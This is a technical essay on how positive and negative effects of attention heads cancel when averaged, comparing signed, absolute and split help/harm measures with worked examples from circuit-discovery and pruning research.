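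A head can hurt most of the time and still help on average if its help is larger than its harm. Say that a head raises the loss by 0.01 on 60% of predictions and lowers it by 0.04 on the other 40%. Its signed mean, with help counted as positive, is

0.4 × 0.04 − 0.6 × 0.01 = +0.010

The absolute mean is 0.022, so the cancellation share is about 0.55. The head would look harmful if a researcher counted how often it helps, but the signed mean makes it look mildly useful. More than half of the head's effect on the loss cancels out in that mean.

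A head's effects on ordinary text are unlikely to all have the same sign. Probabilities sum to one, so a head that makes one continuation more likely makes the others less likely. A head that promotes "Obama" after "Barack" helps when "Obama" comes next and hurts when "Hussein" does.

The 25% figure shows that mixed signs are normal, but for the same reason it doesn't show how much harm these heads do. A count gives a change of 0.0001 the same weight as a change of 1, so head D in the example above would seem to hurt on half of all inputs even though it does nothing.

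Positive and negative effects can also cancel when researchers average over a group of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) studies the name task using edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. It groups the edges by the role of the head they start from and plots the attribution scores for each role. As expected, edges from the name movers mostly help and edges from the negative name movers mostly hurt. For the heads that do the earlier work, including the S-inhibition heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, the scores centre on zero.

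Averaging the signed scores for each role would make only the last step of the circuit seem to matter, although that step relies on the earlier ones. This may be because an early head feeds both kinds of name mover, so the same signal helps along one edge and hurts along another. But the scores could also centre on zero because most edges in the group do very little, and the centre alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

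### How one explanation can score both 82% and 45%

The 82% and 45% that McDougall and colleagues report for copy suppression's share of head 10.7's effect on the loss come from the same test, in which they trimmed away everything else the head does. Only the averaging differs:

share of net effect = 1 − (average change after trimming the head) / (average change after removing its direct effect)

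share of absolute effect = 1 − (average size of change after trimming) / (average size of change after removal)

Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel in the first formula. An invented example with four predictions gives results close to the real ones. Its numbers are in units of 0.01 of loss, and a positive number means the loss went up.

| Prediction | Direct effect removed | Only copy suppression left |
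|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +1 |
| 2 | +4 | +3.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | +5 | +1 |
| Sum of sizes | 15 | 8 |

On prediction 1, copy suppression does most of what the whole head does. On the other three it does much less, so the trimmed head leaves the loss too high on prediction 2 and too low on predictions 3 and 4. These errors cancel, because they total +3.5 on prediction 2 and −3.5 on predictions 3 and 4. Copy suppression accounts for 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of the net effect, but 1 − 8/15, or 47%, of the absolute effect.

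Copy suppression accounts for a larger share of the real head's effect on the predictions where that effect is largest. McDougall and colleagues found that it accounts for 73.3% of the absolute change in loss among the 1% of predictions where the head changes the loss most, compared with 45% overall. The pattern is weaker when the effect is measured by KL divergence, which also can't cancel between predictions. By that measure, the share is 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where removing the head changes the model's output most, and 76.9% overall.

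They think the overall figure is probably poor because the head isn't very useful for a large number of predictions. The test's design also contributes, because it discards any slight change the head makes to the probability of an unlikely token that turns out to be right.

### Cancellation across token positions

The signed number for each input is often itself a sum, because a head works at every position in the text and many methods add up its scores across positions before averaging over inputs. Taking the absolute value of each sum prevents cancellation between inputs, but it doesn't undo cancellation that has already happened between positions within an input.

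Suppose a component has scores of +3 and −1 at two positions in one prompt and +1 and −4 at the same positions in another.

| When the researcher takes absolute values | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adding | (3 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 2 | 4.5 |
| After adding over positions | (2 + 3) / 2 | 2.5 |
| After adding over positions and prompts | (2 − 3) / 2, without its sign | 0.5 |

The middle row is the absolute mean, and the last row is the size of the mean. The absolute mean leaves out almost half of the total in the first row, even though it looks like the safe choice.

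Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this matters for GPT-2 small on the name task. They ranked the model's edges by importance in two ways, which correspond to the first two rows of the table. Both rankings avoid cancellation between prompts, so any difference between them comes from cancellation between positions within a prompt. As a control, they compared rankings from the same method on different subsets of the data.

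| Edges compared | Edges that differ between the two methods | Edges that differ in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

About one in six of the most important edges therefore depends on whether effects at different positions can cancel, over four times as many as would change with different data. The two methods disagree most at the top of the ranking, where researchers tend to look first. Within the top 1%, their rank correlation is 0.760, compared with 0.985 in the control.

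A second measurement suggests much less cancellation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They computed a separate attribution score for every edge at every position, using a method that averages the gradient over several steps between the original and the replacement. When they added up the signed scores over positions, 7% to 13% of the total absolute score cancelled.

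This figure is low partly because of the task. The original and altered prompts are identical until the sequence starts to repeat, so the scores before that point are exactly zero and only five positions have scores that can cancel. The last of these, where the model makes its prediction, accounts for 64% to 74% of the total absolute score. In the name task, the information passes through several positions on its way to the end of the sentence, so there are more opportunities for effects of opposite sign to cancel.

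The two results also measure different things. Haklay and colleagues counted edges that changed places in a ranking, where a small loss of score can push an edge below a cutoff, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much of the score disappears. Their analysis also keeps only one score per edge and position for a whole set of prompts, so effects that cancelled between prompts were lost before they took an absolute value. The 7% to 13% therefore includes only cancellation across positions.

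Haklay and colleagues propose scoring each edge separately at each position instead of adding its scores over positions. A circuit (the set of components and connections that researchers propose carries out a task) can then include an edge at one position and leave it out at another. They tried this on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. The circuits they found matched the full model's performance about as well as circuits from the older method, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that reduction has nothing to do with signs, since a circuit that includes an edge at one position no longer has to include it at all the others.

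This works directly only if every prompt has the same layout. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then add up the signed scores within each span and average the totals over prompts. This prevents effects from cancelling between spans, but they can still cancel within a span or between prompts.

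Summing absolute scores across positions avoids cancellation, but it can rank an edge with tiny scores at many positions above an edge with one large score at a single position. Haklay and colleagues compared this sum with the largest absolute score at any one position and found that 17.5% of the top 1% of edges differed, almost the same share as for cancellation.

### Cancellation between paths

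Even at a single position of a single prompt, a head's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs.

The name movers, for example, raise the logit of "Mary" directly, but they also cause heads 10.7 and 11.10 to push it down. Removing the name movers leaves these two negative heads with much less to suppress, which makes up for some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers together and measured how each later head's contribution changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model but more when the name movers are missing.

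An ordinary ablation measures only the net result. Averaging absolute values over prompts doesn't help, because the subtraction has already happened within each prompt. Measuring the direct effect separately does help, but it misses the contribution of components at earlier positions in the text. As Kramár and colleagues point out, these components have no direct effect on the final prediction, however much later components depend on them.

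Gradient estimates are especially unreliable when the paths nearly cancel. If a head has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, its true total effect is +0.5. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by just 5% gives an estimate of 10 − 9.975 = +0.025, which is 20 times too small, and the head would probably not make the shortlist for a proper check.

Kramár and colleagues designed a correction for this, called GradDrop, as part of their improved method AtP*. For a model with L layers it works as follows:

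1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through that layer's output to zero, so that the estimate ignores every path through it.
2. Estimate the head's effect from the paths that remain, and take the absolute value.
3. Do this for each of the L layers in turn, add up the results and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the L estimates, the one that blocks the head's own layer, is always zero.

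In the example above, suppose that the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 10. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten changes nothing and gives 0.025. The GradDrop estimate is

(10 + 0 + 10 × 0.025) / 11 ≈ 0.93

This is nearly twice the true effect of 0.5, but the head is now far more likely to make the shortlist, which is all that Kramár and colleagues wanted from GradDrop. The method needs one backward pass per layer instead of a single one, though they note that reusing intermediate results cuts the computation roughly in half.

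They tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, with a prompt asking for Barcelona's country. To check whether cancellation caused the worst misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For two of the three most serious misses that GradDrop repaired, the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2. A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effects offset at least nine-tenths of the direct one. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation behind that miss must have been between indirect paths.

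GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. The paths tend to nearly cancel only on particular prompts, so a component that the gradient misses on one prompt usually gets a reasonable estimate on others. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each prompt before averaging, so the good estimates don't cancel out. They recommend the full AtP* method for a single pair of prompts but leave out GradDrop for larger sets.

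Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* is incomplete because it corrects for curvature at the component itself but not in the network after it. In three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Their objection seems fair for the part of AtP* that deals with attention weights, but less so for GradDrop, which blocks whole layers downstream.

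Their correction adds the second-order term to the gradient estimate, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. If that term accounted for all of the missing 0.475 in the example, the corrected estimate would be +0.5. The second term would then be 19 times as large as the first, the kind of imbalance their reliability check is designed to detect. When one step isn't accurate enough, they split the replacement into several smaller steps. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

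The second-order correction also keeps the sign. GradDrop averages absolute values over layers, so it can detect a head that the gradient missed. But this discards the sign, so the researcher still has to ablate the head to learn whether it helps or hurts.

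## When is the average absolute effect a better measure?

The absolute mean keeps help and harm from cancelling, but it doesn't show which of the two a head does more of. That hardly matters for some purposes, such as pruning, in which engineers make a network smaller and faster by deleting the parts that do least. A part with large effects in both directions isn't among the parts to delete, even if its signed mean is zero.

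Much of the case for absolute values comes from pruning. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) removed feature maps from networks that classify images. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where in an image the network detects some pattern. To score a map on one image, they multiply its value at each position by the gradient of the loss with respect to that value, average the products over positions and take the absolute value. Apart from the missing sign and a constant factor, this is the attribution score for replacing the map with zeros. They then average the scores over images. They call this the Taylor criterion, after the Taylor expansion it is based on.

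### Why signed gradient scores average to zero

Imagine a dial ξ on an attention head that multiplies the head's output. At 1 the head is intact, and at 0 it is gone. Turning the dial from 1 to 1.01 has exactly the same effect as making the head's output matrix W_O 1% larger. If that lowered the average loss on the training data, further training would enlarge the matrix, and if it raised the loss, further training would shrink it. Once training has converged, the average loss has no slope in either direction:

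average over x of ∂L(x)/∂ξ = 0

On a single input, the attribution score for zero ablation is this slope with its sign reversed. The signed mean of the attribution scores is therefore about zero whether or not the head has much effect on individual inputs. Molchanov and colleagues similarly note that, for feature maps late in training, the average of the gradient term offers little useful information.

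This applies only to the training loss, averaged over the training data. Nothing forces the slopes to average to zero when the score is the logit difference on Mary and John prompts, so the signed mean is still informative there. (Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights towards zero, also leaves a small slope.)

The argument also concerns gradients, not ablation. Suppose the average loss is 3 + 0.2(1 − ξ)². The slope at ξ = 1 is zero, yet removing the head raises the loss by 0.2. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, assumes the slope is zero and estimates this rise from the curvature instead. Molchanov and colleagues preferred to use the gradient, partly because curvature takes longer to compute. In their implementation, scoring the maps by Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long.

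### What the absolute mean measures instead

Although the scores average to zero, they still vary from one input to the next. Suppose that a score y follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Negative and positive values contribute equally to the average size, so it is twice the contribution from the positive half:

average of |y| = 2 · ∫ y · exp(−y²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dy, from 0 to infinity

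The integral of y · exp(−y²/2σ²) over this range is σ², which gives

average of |y| = 2σ² / (σ√(2π)) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

|y| has a half-normal distribution, and this is its mean. It is proportional to the standard deviation of y, as in Molchanov and colleagues' formula, although they write that it is proportional to the variance. If every score doubles, the mean of |y| doubles and the variance of y quadruples. Under these assumptions, both measures rank components in the same order, but the gaps between components differ.

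The factor is 0.80 for a bell curve but can differ for other distributions. If half of the scores are +2 and half are −2, the absolute mean equals the standard deviation. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the factor is 0.71. Two heads with the same standard deviation can therefore have different absolute means.

When the scores follow a bell curve around a mean μ other than zero, the formula becomes

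average of |y| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/2σ²) + |μ| · (2Φ(|μ|/σ) − 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table shows what this gives for a few values of μ.

| Size of the mean | Absolute mean | Cancellation share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80σ | 1 |
| 0.5σ | 0.90σ | 0.44 |
| σ | 1.17σ | 0.14 |
| 2σ | 2.02σ | 0.01 |

Once the mean is twice the standard deviation, hardly any scores have the opposite sign from the mean, so taking absolute values before averaging gives almost the same result as taking them after.

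### Should pruning ignore direction?

Molchanov and colleagues compared two orders for removing feature maps from VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 of them. They had further trained the network to recognise 200 species of birds, and it reached 72.2% accuracy on the test images. They first removed each map on its own and recorded the change in loss, a direct measurement they call the oracle. They then removed maps cumulatively in each order. "Oracle-loss" starts with the maps whose removal lowers the loss most, while "oracle-abs" starts with those whose removal changes the loss least in either direction.

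Suppose removing four maps, one at a time, changes the loss by −0.05, −0.001, +0.002 and +0.03. Oracle-loss removes them in that order. Oracle-abs removes the −0.001 map first and the −0.05 map last, even though removing the −0.05 map lowers the loss the most.

Oracle-abs kept accuracy higher, which surprised Molchanov and colleagues. They argue that removing maps with large effects makes the network unstable, and that the instability builds up over many removals even when each removal alone would lower the loss. This is plausible because the oracle measured each map with the rest of the network intact. After a few hundred deletions, later layers receive quite different inputs, and a map that used to do harm may no longer do so.

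The experiment was a severe test of oracle-loss because Molchanov and colleagues neither retrained the network nor updated the order between removals. Measuring again after each removal might have stopped the signed order from removing maps that were no longer harmful. They also plotted accuracy on the training images, so the result doesn't show which order does better on new images.

It also provides no evidence about cancellation, because both orders use the change in loss over the whole training set, where help on some images has already offset harm on others. Oracle-abs therefore uses the absolute value of the mean change, not the mean of the absolute changes. A map that lowers the loss by 2 on half the images and raises it by 2 on the rest would count as having no effect in both orders, and oracle-abs would remove it among the first.

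The Taylor criterion avoids cancellation between images, so it estimates a different quantity from oracle-abs. Molchanov and colleagues still used oracle-abs to judge it. For the bird network, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 with scores rescaled within each layer, but only 0.14 without rescaling. Within single layers, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.95. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the gradient estimate, but some may come from maps with mixed effects, which the Taylor criterion ranks higher.

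### A score for attention heads

Michel and colleagues adapted the Taylor criterion to attention heads. Their importance score uses the dial ξ:

importance of h = average over x of | ∂L(x)/∂ξ | = average over x of | Att(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att(x) |

Here Att(x) is the head's output on all of input x. A single dial multiplies the output at every position, so the slope with respect to the dial is a sum over positions. The absolute value comes after this sum and before the average over inputs, so effects can still cancel between positions but not between inputs.

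Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial because, without it, highly positive and highly negative contributions from different inputs could cancel out. The absolute value matters even more when the heads of a converged model are scored on its own training data, because without it every head's score would be close to zero.

They rescaled the scores within each layer and removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads without a noticeable drop in BLEU, and 40% of the heads in BERT, a language model, without a noticeable drop in its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. That is about 58 heads in both cases, because the translation model has 288 heads and BERT has 144. Beyond these points, performance fell sharply.

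Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order given by their single-head ablations, starting with those whose removal improved BLEU or accuracy most. The importance score gave better results. It would be easy to read this as proof that absolute values beat signed ones, but the two orders differ in several other ways:

- The importance score measures the loss, while the ablations measured BLEU or accuracy.
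- The importance score is a gradient estimate, and the ablations removed the head completely.
- Michel and colleagues rescaled the importance scores by layer.
- They computed the scores for the translation model on test sets from 2009 to 2012, but ran the ablations on the 2013 set.

The difference in data should, if anything, have favoured the ablation order, because the pruned translation model was also tested on the 2013 set used for the ablations. The change of metric could easily matter more than whether the scores keep their sign. Most single-head ablations changed BLEU so little that much of the order may be due to chance. A fair test would compute the same gradient scores on the same data, with and without the absolute value.

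### How much better is it than random pruning?

Pruning many heads chosen by a score without losing accuracy is weak evidence for the score if almost any other choice of heads would work as well. *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* reports that a large fraction of the heads in BERT and in translation models can be removed at random with limited effect on accuracy.

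In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) compared removing BERT's attention heads according to Michel et al.'s score with removing them at random. The figures below are averages over eight language tasks, on which the intact model scored 86.80.

| Heads removed | At random | Lowest importance first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 |

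When Choi and colleagues removed 10% of the heads, the score did less than one point better than chance, but at 50% it did almost ten points better. The score does seem to find the heads that matter, although light pruning barely tests it. They still think it is incomplete because it doesn't account for how a head spreads its attention. Combining it with a measure of how concentrated the attention is raised the average at 50% to 81.43.

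They also prove that the importance scores give an upper limit on how much pruning can raise the loss, apart from a term for curvature. The gradient estimate of the rise is a sum of signed means, and replacing each one with the mean absolute value can't lower the sum. But replacing each with the absolute value of the mean would also give a valid limit, and a tighter one, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the mean absolute value.

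The same formula also works on a much larger model. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Removing about 70% of the heads did not change average accuracy on 14 tasks much.

JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, applied this measure to a small transformer that reads tables. They trained the model on 40 datasets and, for each one, compared three orders of removing 10, 20, 30 or 40 of its 48 heads. Removing the least important heads first gave the best result in 116 of the 160 comparisons, random removal in 33, and removing the most important heads first in 11.

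### Where the code takes the absolute value

JadAllah and colleagues give Michel et al.'s formula, but their description of the calculation doesn't quite match it. For each batch of examples, they multiply the head's outputs by their gradients and take "the absolute value of the element-wise product summed over the batch". The sum also runs over positions and the entries of each output vector. They might add everything up and then drop the sign, in which case examples in the same batch can cancel, or they might drop the sign of every product before adding, in which case nothing cancels.

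Suppose a batch has two examples. The products of output and gradient are +4 and −1 in the first, which sum to +3, and +2 and −5 in the second, which sum to −3.

| When the sign goes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adding | (4 + 1 + 2 + 5) / 2 | 6 |
| After adding within each example, as in the formula | (3 + 3) / 2 | 3 |
| After adding over the whole batch | (3 − 3) / 2 | 0 |

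If JadAllah and colleagues took absolute values after summing over the batch, their ranking depends on the batch size. For a head whose effects average to zero, the sum over 64 independent examples is typically about 8 times as large as a single effect, so dividing by 64 leaves about an eighth of the average absolute effect. A head that always helps by the same amount keeps its full score. With large batches, the score would therefore be close to the absolute value of the mean effect, and heads with mixed effects would fall in the ranking.

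They said they wrote their own implementation because Michel and colleagues hadn't released one, although Michel and colleagues' paper links to code. Hugging Face, a company that maintains a popular library of language models, also offered an implementation in an example script called *run bertology*. Its documentation describes the script as a way to compute Michel et al.'s score.

This script has a different problem, which a user pointed out in a post on the company's forum, *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*. The script never resets its gradients to zero, so PyTorch, the software it runs on, adds each new gradient to the previous ones. altsoph's *run prune gpt*, which adapts the script for GPT models, also leaves out the reset. After every batch, the adapted code takes the absolute value of a running total of signed gradients, so positive and negative effects can cancel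 even with one example per batch.

With the two examples above, the running total is +3 after one example and 0 after both, so the score is (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 instead of 3. The gap widens with more data. In the earlier four-head example, head B's mixed effects of +2 and −2 gave it an absolute mean four times that of head A, which always helps by 0.5. In the script, head A's running total climbs from 0.5 to 50 over the 100 inputs, and the absolute values of that total add up to 2,525. Head B's running total keeps returning towards zero. If the inputs come in random order, its absolute values add up to about 630 on average, so head A scores about four times as high as head B.

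A later change to the library, Hugging Face's *Remove research projects*, removed the folder that contained the script. Anyone relying on older scores from this code should check whether their copy reset the gradient.

### Error makes the absolute mean too large

Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in a signed mean, but they add up in an absolute mean. Suppose each measured effect m is the true effect e plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The formula for scores with a non-zero mean then gives the expected size of m, with e in place of μ. An idle head gets 0.80σ instead of 0. A head with a true effect of σ gets 1.17σ, which is 17% too high, and one with a true effect of 2σ is less than 1% too high. Error therefore matters most at the bottom of the ranking, where pruning begins.

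Measurement error can also change how heads rank. A head with no effect, measured with an error whose standard deviation is 1, will rank above a head that reliably contributes 0.7 and is measured without error.

Resample ablation adds random error because the result depends on which other input supplies the replacement. The simplest remedy is to test each input with several replacements and average those results, with their signs, before taking the absolute value. Using sixteen replacements instead of one reduces both σ and an idle head's score to a quarter, but takes sixteen times as much compute.

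Two replacements per input are enough for a cheaper check. Call the two measured effects m₁ and m₂. If their errors are independent and average to zero, then

expected value of m₁ · m₂ = e²

because every term that contains an error averages to zero. Averaging the product over inputs estimates the mean squared effect, and an idle head gets about zero however large its errors are.

A researcher who wants to keep using absolute values can use m₁ to decide the sign and m₂ to measure the size. The average of m₂ multiplied by the sign of m₁ is too small if anything, because m₁ sometimes has the wrong sign. This average is zero for a head with no effect and 0.68σ for a true effect of σ, where the ordinary absolute mean is too high at 1.17σ.

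None of this corrects errors from gradient approximation. Repeating the calculation with the same input and replacement reproduces the same error, so averaging the repeats doesn't reduce it. The errors can also make the absolute mean too small, because the gradient can be much too small when a head's attention is nearly saturated. If an estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, the absolute mean is unaffected, while the signed mean includes an error of twice the effect. The remedies are to ablate the heads that matter for the conclusion or to split the replacement into smaller steps, as Zhang and Wang do.

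### Squared gradients and KL divergence

Some scores square the slope for each input instead of taking its absolute value. The average is then μ² + σ², the squared mean of the slopes plus their variance. The squaring has to come before the averaging, since positive and negative slopes would otherwise cancel.

Squares give more weight to large effects. In the earlier example, the head that raises the score by 6 on one prompt in 120 has a tenth of the average absolute effect of a head that adds 0.5 on every prompt. But the square roots of their mean squares are 0.55 and 0.5, so the first head ranks slightly higher. A researcher looking for specialised heads may prefer this, but one freak input can also raise a head's rank in this way. Random error is easier to correct, because it adds σ² to the mean square whatever the true effect is, and a researcher who knows σ can subtract it.

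*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) describes a related score built from the norm of a gradient matrix. A norm is never negative, so this score also doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. The method recomputes the scores as it prunes, whereas the VGG-16 experiment used fixed orders. With about 20% of its heads left, BERT had an accuracy of 90.08%, down from 96.82%.

KL divergence also behaves more like a square than an absolute value. For a small change in the logits, it is about half the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability, so doubling a small effect roughly quadruples the divergence. In the three-token Mary and John example, one removal lowered the logit of "Mary" by 1 and another raised it by 1. The approximation gives 0.066 for both, while the exact values were 0.08 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

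Researchers can compute KL divergence without a correct answer, so they can use it on any text. It also picks up changes that don't affect the correct token's probability. But it doesn't work well with attribution scores. The divergence from the intact model has its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so its gradient there is also zero, and the first-order estimate is zero for every head.

With any of these scores, a head that helps a lot can look the same as one that hurts a lot. Bansal and colleagues scored the 64 feed-forward layers (MLPs) of OPT-66B differently from its heads. Because there were so few layers, they could remove each in turn and record the signed change in accuracy. On two tasks, removing a single layer could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in either direction. If some of the model's 4,608 heads were doing similar damage, their unsigned importance scores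 would have been high, and those heads would have seemed worth keeping.

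## What is gained by totalling help and harm separately?

One way to keep the direction of a head's effects without letting them cancel is to add up the help and the harm separately.

The help total averages a head's effects after setting every negative one to zero. The harm total does the same for the negative effects, with the minus sign dropped:

help total = (1/N) · sum over x of max(e(h, x), 0)

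harm total = (1/N) · sum over x of max(−e(h, x), 0)

The help and harm totals are both averaged over all N inputs, including those where the head has no effect. A head with effects of +3 and −1 on two inputs has a help total of 1.5 and a harm total of 0.5.

On any single input, at least one of the two parts is zero. If the effect e is positive, the parts are e and 0, and if it is negative, they are 0 and −e. In both cases

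e = max(e, 0) − max(−e, 0)

|e| = max(e, 0) + max(−e, 0)

Averaging each line over the inputs gives

signed mean = help total − harm total

absolute mean = help total + harm total

Adding or subtracting these two equations and halving the result gives the totals back:

help total = (absolute mean + signed mean) / 2

harm total = (absolute mean − signed mean) / 2

A reader can work out the help and harm totals from the signed and absolute means, and vice versa, so the gain is mostly in readability. A signed mean of 0.010 with an absolute mean of 0.022 takes some thought to interpret, but from a help total of 0.016 and a harm total of 0.006, a reader can see directly how much the head helps and how much it harms. The cancellation share is twice the smaller total divided by the sum of the two.

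For the four invented heads from earlier, the totals look like this:

| Head | Help total | Harm total | Share of inputs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always helps | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| B, large mixed effects | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C, always hurts | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| D, random error only | about 0.24 | about 0.24 | about 50% |

Head D's totals should both be zero, but measurement error inflates them just as it inflates the absolute mean.

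The last column shows how widely the harm is spread, which the totals don't. A harm total of 0.1 could come from a head that lowers the score by 10 on one input in a hundred, or from one that lowers it by 0.2 on half of them. Someone worried about rare, serious failures would care much more about the first head. Dividing the harm total by the share of inputs harmed gives the average harm on those inputs, which is 10 for the first head and 0.2 for the second.

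Counting only harm above a threshold, set in advance based on the size of the measurement error, helps keep tiny losses from inflating the share.

### An older version of the same problem

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each input to a computer model, for instance a climate model, affects its output. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap way to find the few inputs that matter, using what he called elementary effects. The analyst changes one input (a "factor") by a step Δ, leaves the others alone, and computes

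elementary effect = (output after the step − output before it) / Δ

The analyst repeats this at randomly chosen settings of the other factors, then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results. A factor corresponds to a head, and the random settings correspond to the inputs on which a researcher tests the head.

Opposite effects cancel in μ, as they do in the signed mean. Morris dealt with this by also looking at σ, because effects that cancel give a low μ but a high σ.

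Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, found it inefficient to read two measures together for models with many inputs and outputs. They proposed μ* ("mu-star"), the average of the absolute elementary effects, which is the same calculation as the absolute mean. They acknowledge that μ* loses the sign, but μ, the signed average, takes no extra computation, so an analyst can compare the two. If both are high, the effect always has the same sign, by their rule, and if μ is low while μ* is high, the signs are mixed.

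The first half of that rule is too strong. Effects of +5 and −1 in equal numbers give μ = 2 and μ* = 3, which are both high even though the signs differ. The signs all agree only when the absolute value of μ equals μ*.

Practitioners often report μ, μ* and σ together, because the same model runs supply all three and σ adds information about how much a factor's effect varies. A factor whose effect is always +1 and a factor whose effect is 0 half of the time and +2 the other half both have μ and μ* of 1, but σ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A large σ means that a factor's effect depends on the settings of the other factors or on its own starting value. For an attention head, it would mean that the head's effect depends on something about the input, which the researcher can then try to identify.

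*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, an early method for neural networks that treated positive and negative contributions separately. DeepLIFT divides a network's output among its inputs. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and can split the difference into a positive and a negative part. If a neuron receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, the net change is zero, and a method that follows only the net change would credit neither source.

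The DeepLIFT paper shows why separating positive and negative parts matters with a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zero, the simpler of DeepLIFT's rules gives all the credit for the output of 3 to the second number, although both numbers determine which is smaller. The rule that handles positive and negative parts separately gives each number 1.5. Under the simpler rule, the first number's positive and negative contributions cancel inside the network on a single example, so totalling a head's help and harm over many examples wouldn't reveal the cancellation.

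### Helping the right answer or favouring a fixed one

So far, the sign of an effect has shown whether a head pushes towards or away from the correct answer. But a head can also push consistently towards one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose half of the correct answers on a yes/no test are "yes" and half are "no", and a head adds 1 to the logit of "no" on every question. If the score is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the head's effect is +1 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, so its signed mean is zero. If the score is instead the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes", the effect is +1 on every question.

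A head that adds 1 to whichever answer is correct has the opposite pattern:

| Head | Mean effect, correct minus wrong | Mean effect, "no" minus "yes" | Absolute mean, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours "no" | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Always favours the right answer | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores agree wherever "no" is correct and have opposite signs wherever "yes" is correct. Each effect has the same size under both scores, so the absolute mean doesn't distinguish these heads.

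A researcher can get both results from one run by averaging each head's ordinary effects separately over the questions where "no" is correct (a) and those where "yes" is correct (b). On a balanced test, the signed mean is (a + b)/2 and the push towards "no" is (a − b)/2. On an unbalanced test, the signed mean also depends on the push towards "no". If "no" is correct on 70% of the questions, for example, the head that always favours "no" has a signed mean of +0.4 and so seems to help.

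Average accuracy has the same weakness. A model that gets every "no" question right but only 20% of the "yes" questions has a respectable average of 60%. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline instead of their mean.

### Heads that attend to "No"

In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that cause this kind of bias. They turned reasoning problems into yes/no questions by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?". The models, including GPT-4 and several with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were usually right when they answered "yes" but missed many of the questions where "yes" was correct.

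The prompts told the model to answer Yes or No, so both words appeared in the instructions. For each head, Yu and colleagues compared the attention it paid to each word:

negative attention score = sum over positions of (A_yes + A_no) · log(A_no / A_yes)

Here A_yes and A_no are the attention weights on the two words, and the sum runs over the positions after the instructions. A head that gives 0.20 to "No" and 0.05 to "Yes" at one position adds 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. The sign shows which word gets more attention, and the first factor keeps the score small for heads that ignore both. (Yu and colleagues call the high-scoring ones negative attention heads, but these are a different thing from negative heads such as 10.7, which lower a token's logit.)

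The score was measured on 1,500 questions, 500 each from general knowledge, mathematics and logic. Summed over all heads, it correlated with the model's confidence in "no" at between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on the model. Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same from one subject to another, counting only heads that ranked near the top on at least 90% of the questions, so the preference seems to have little to do with the question.

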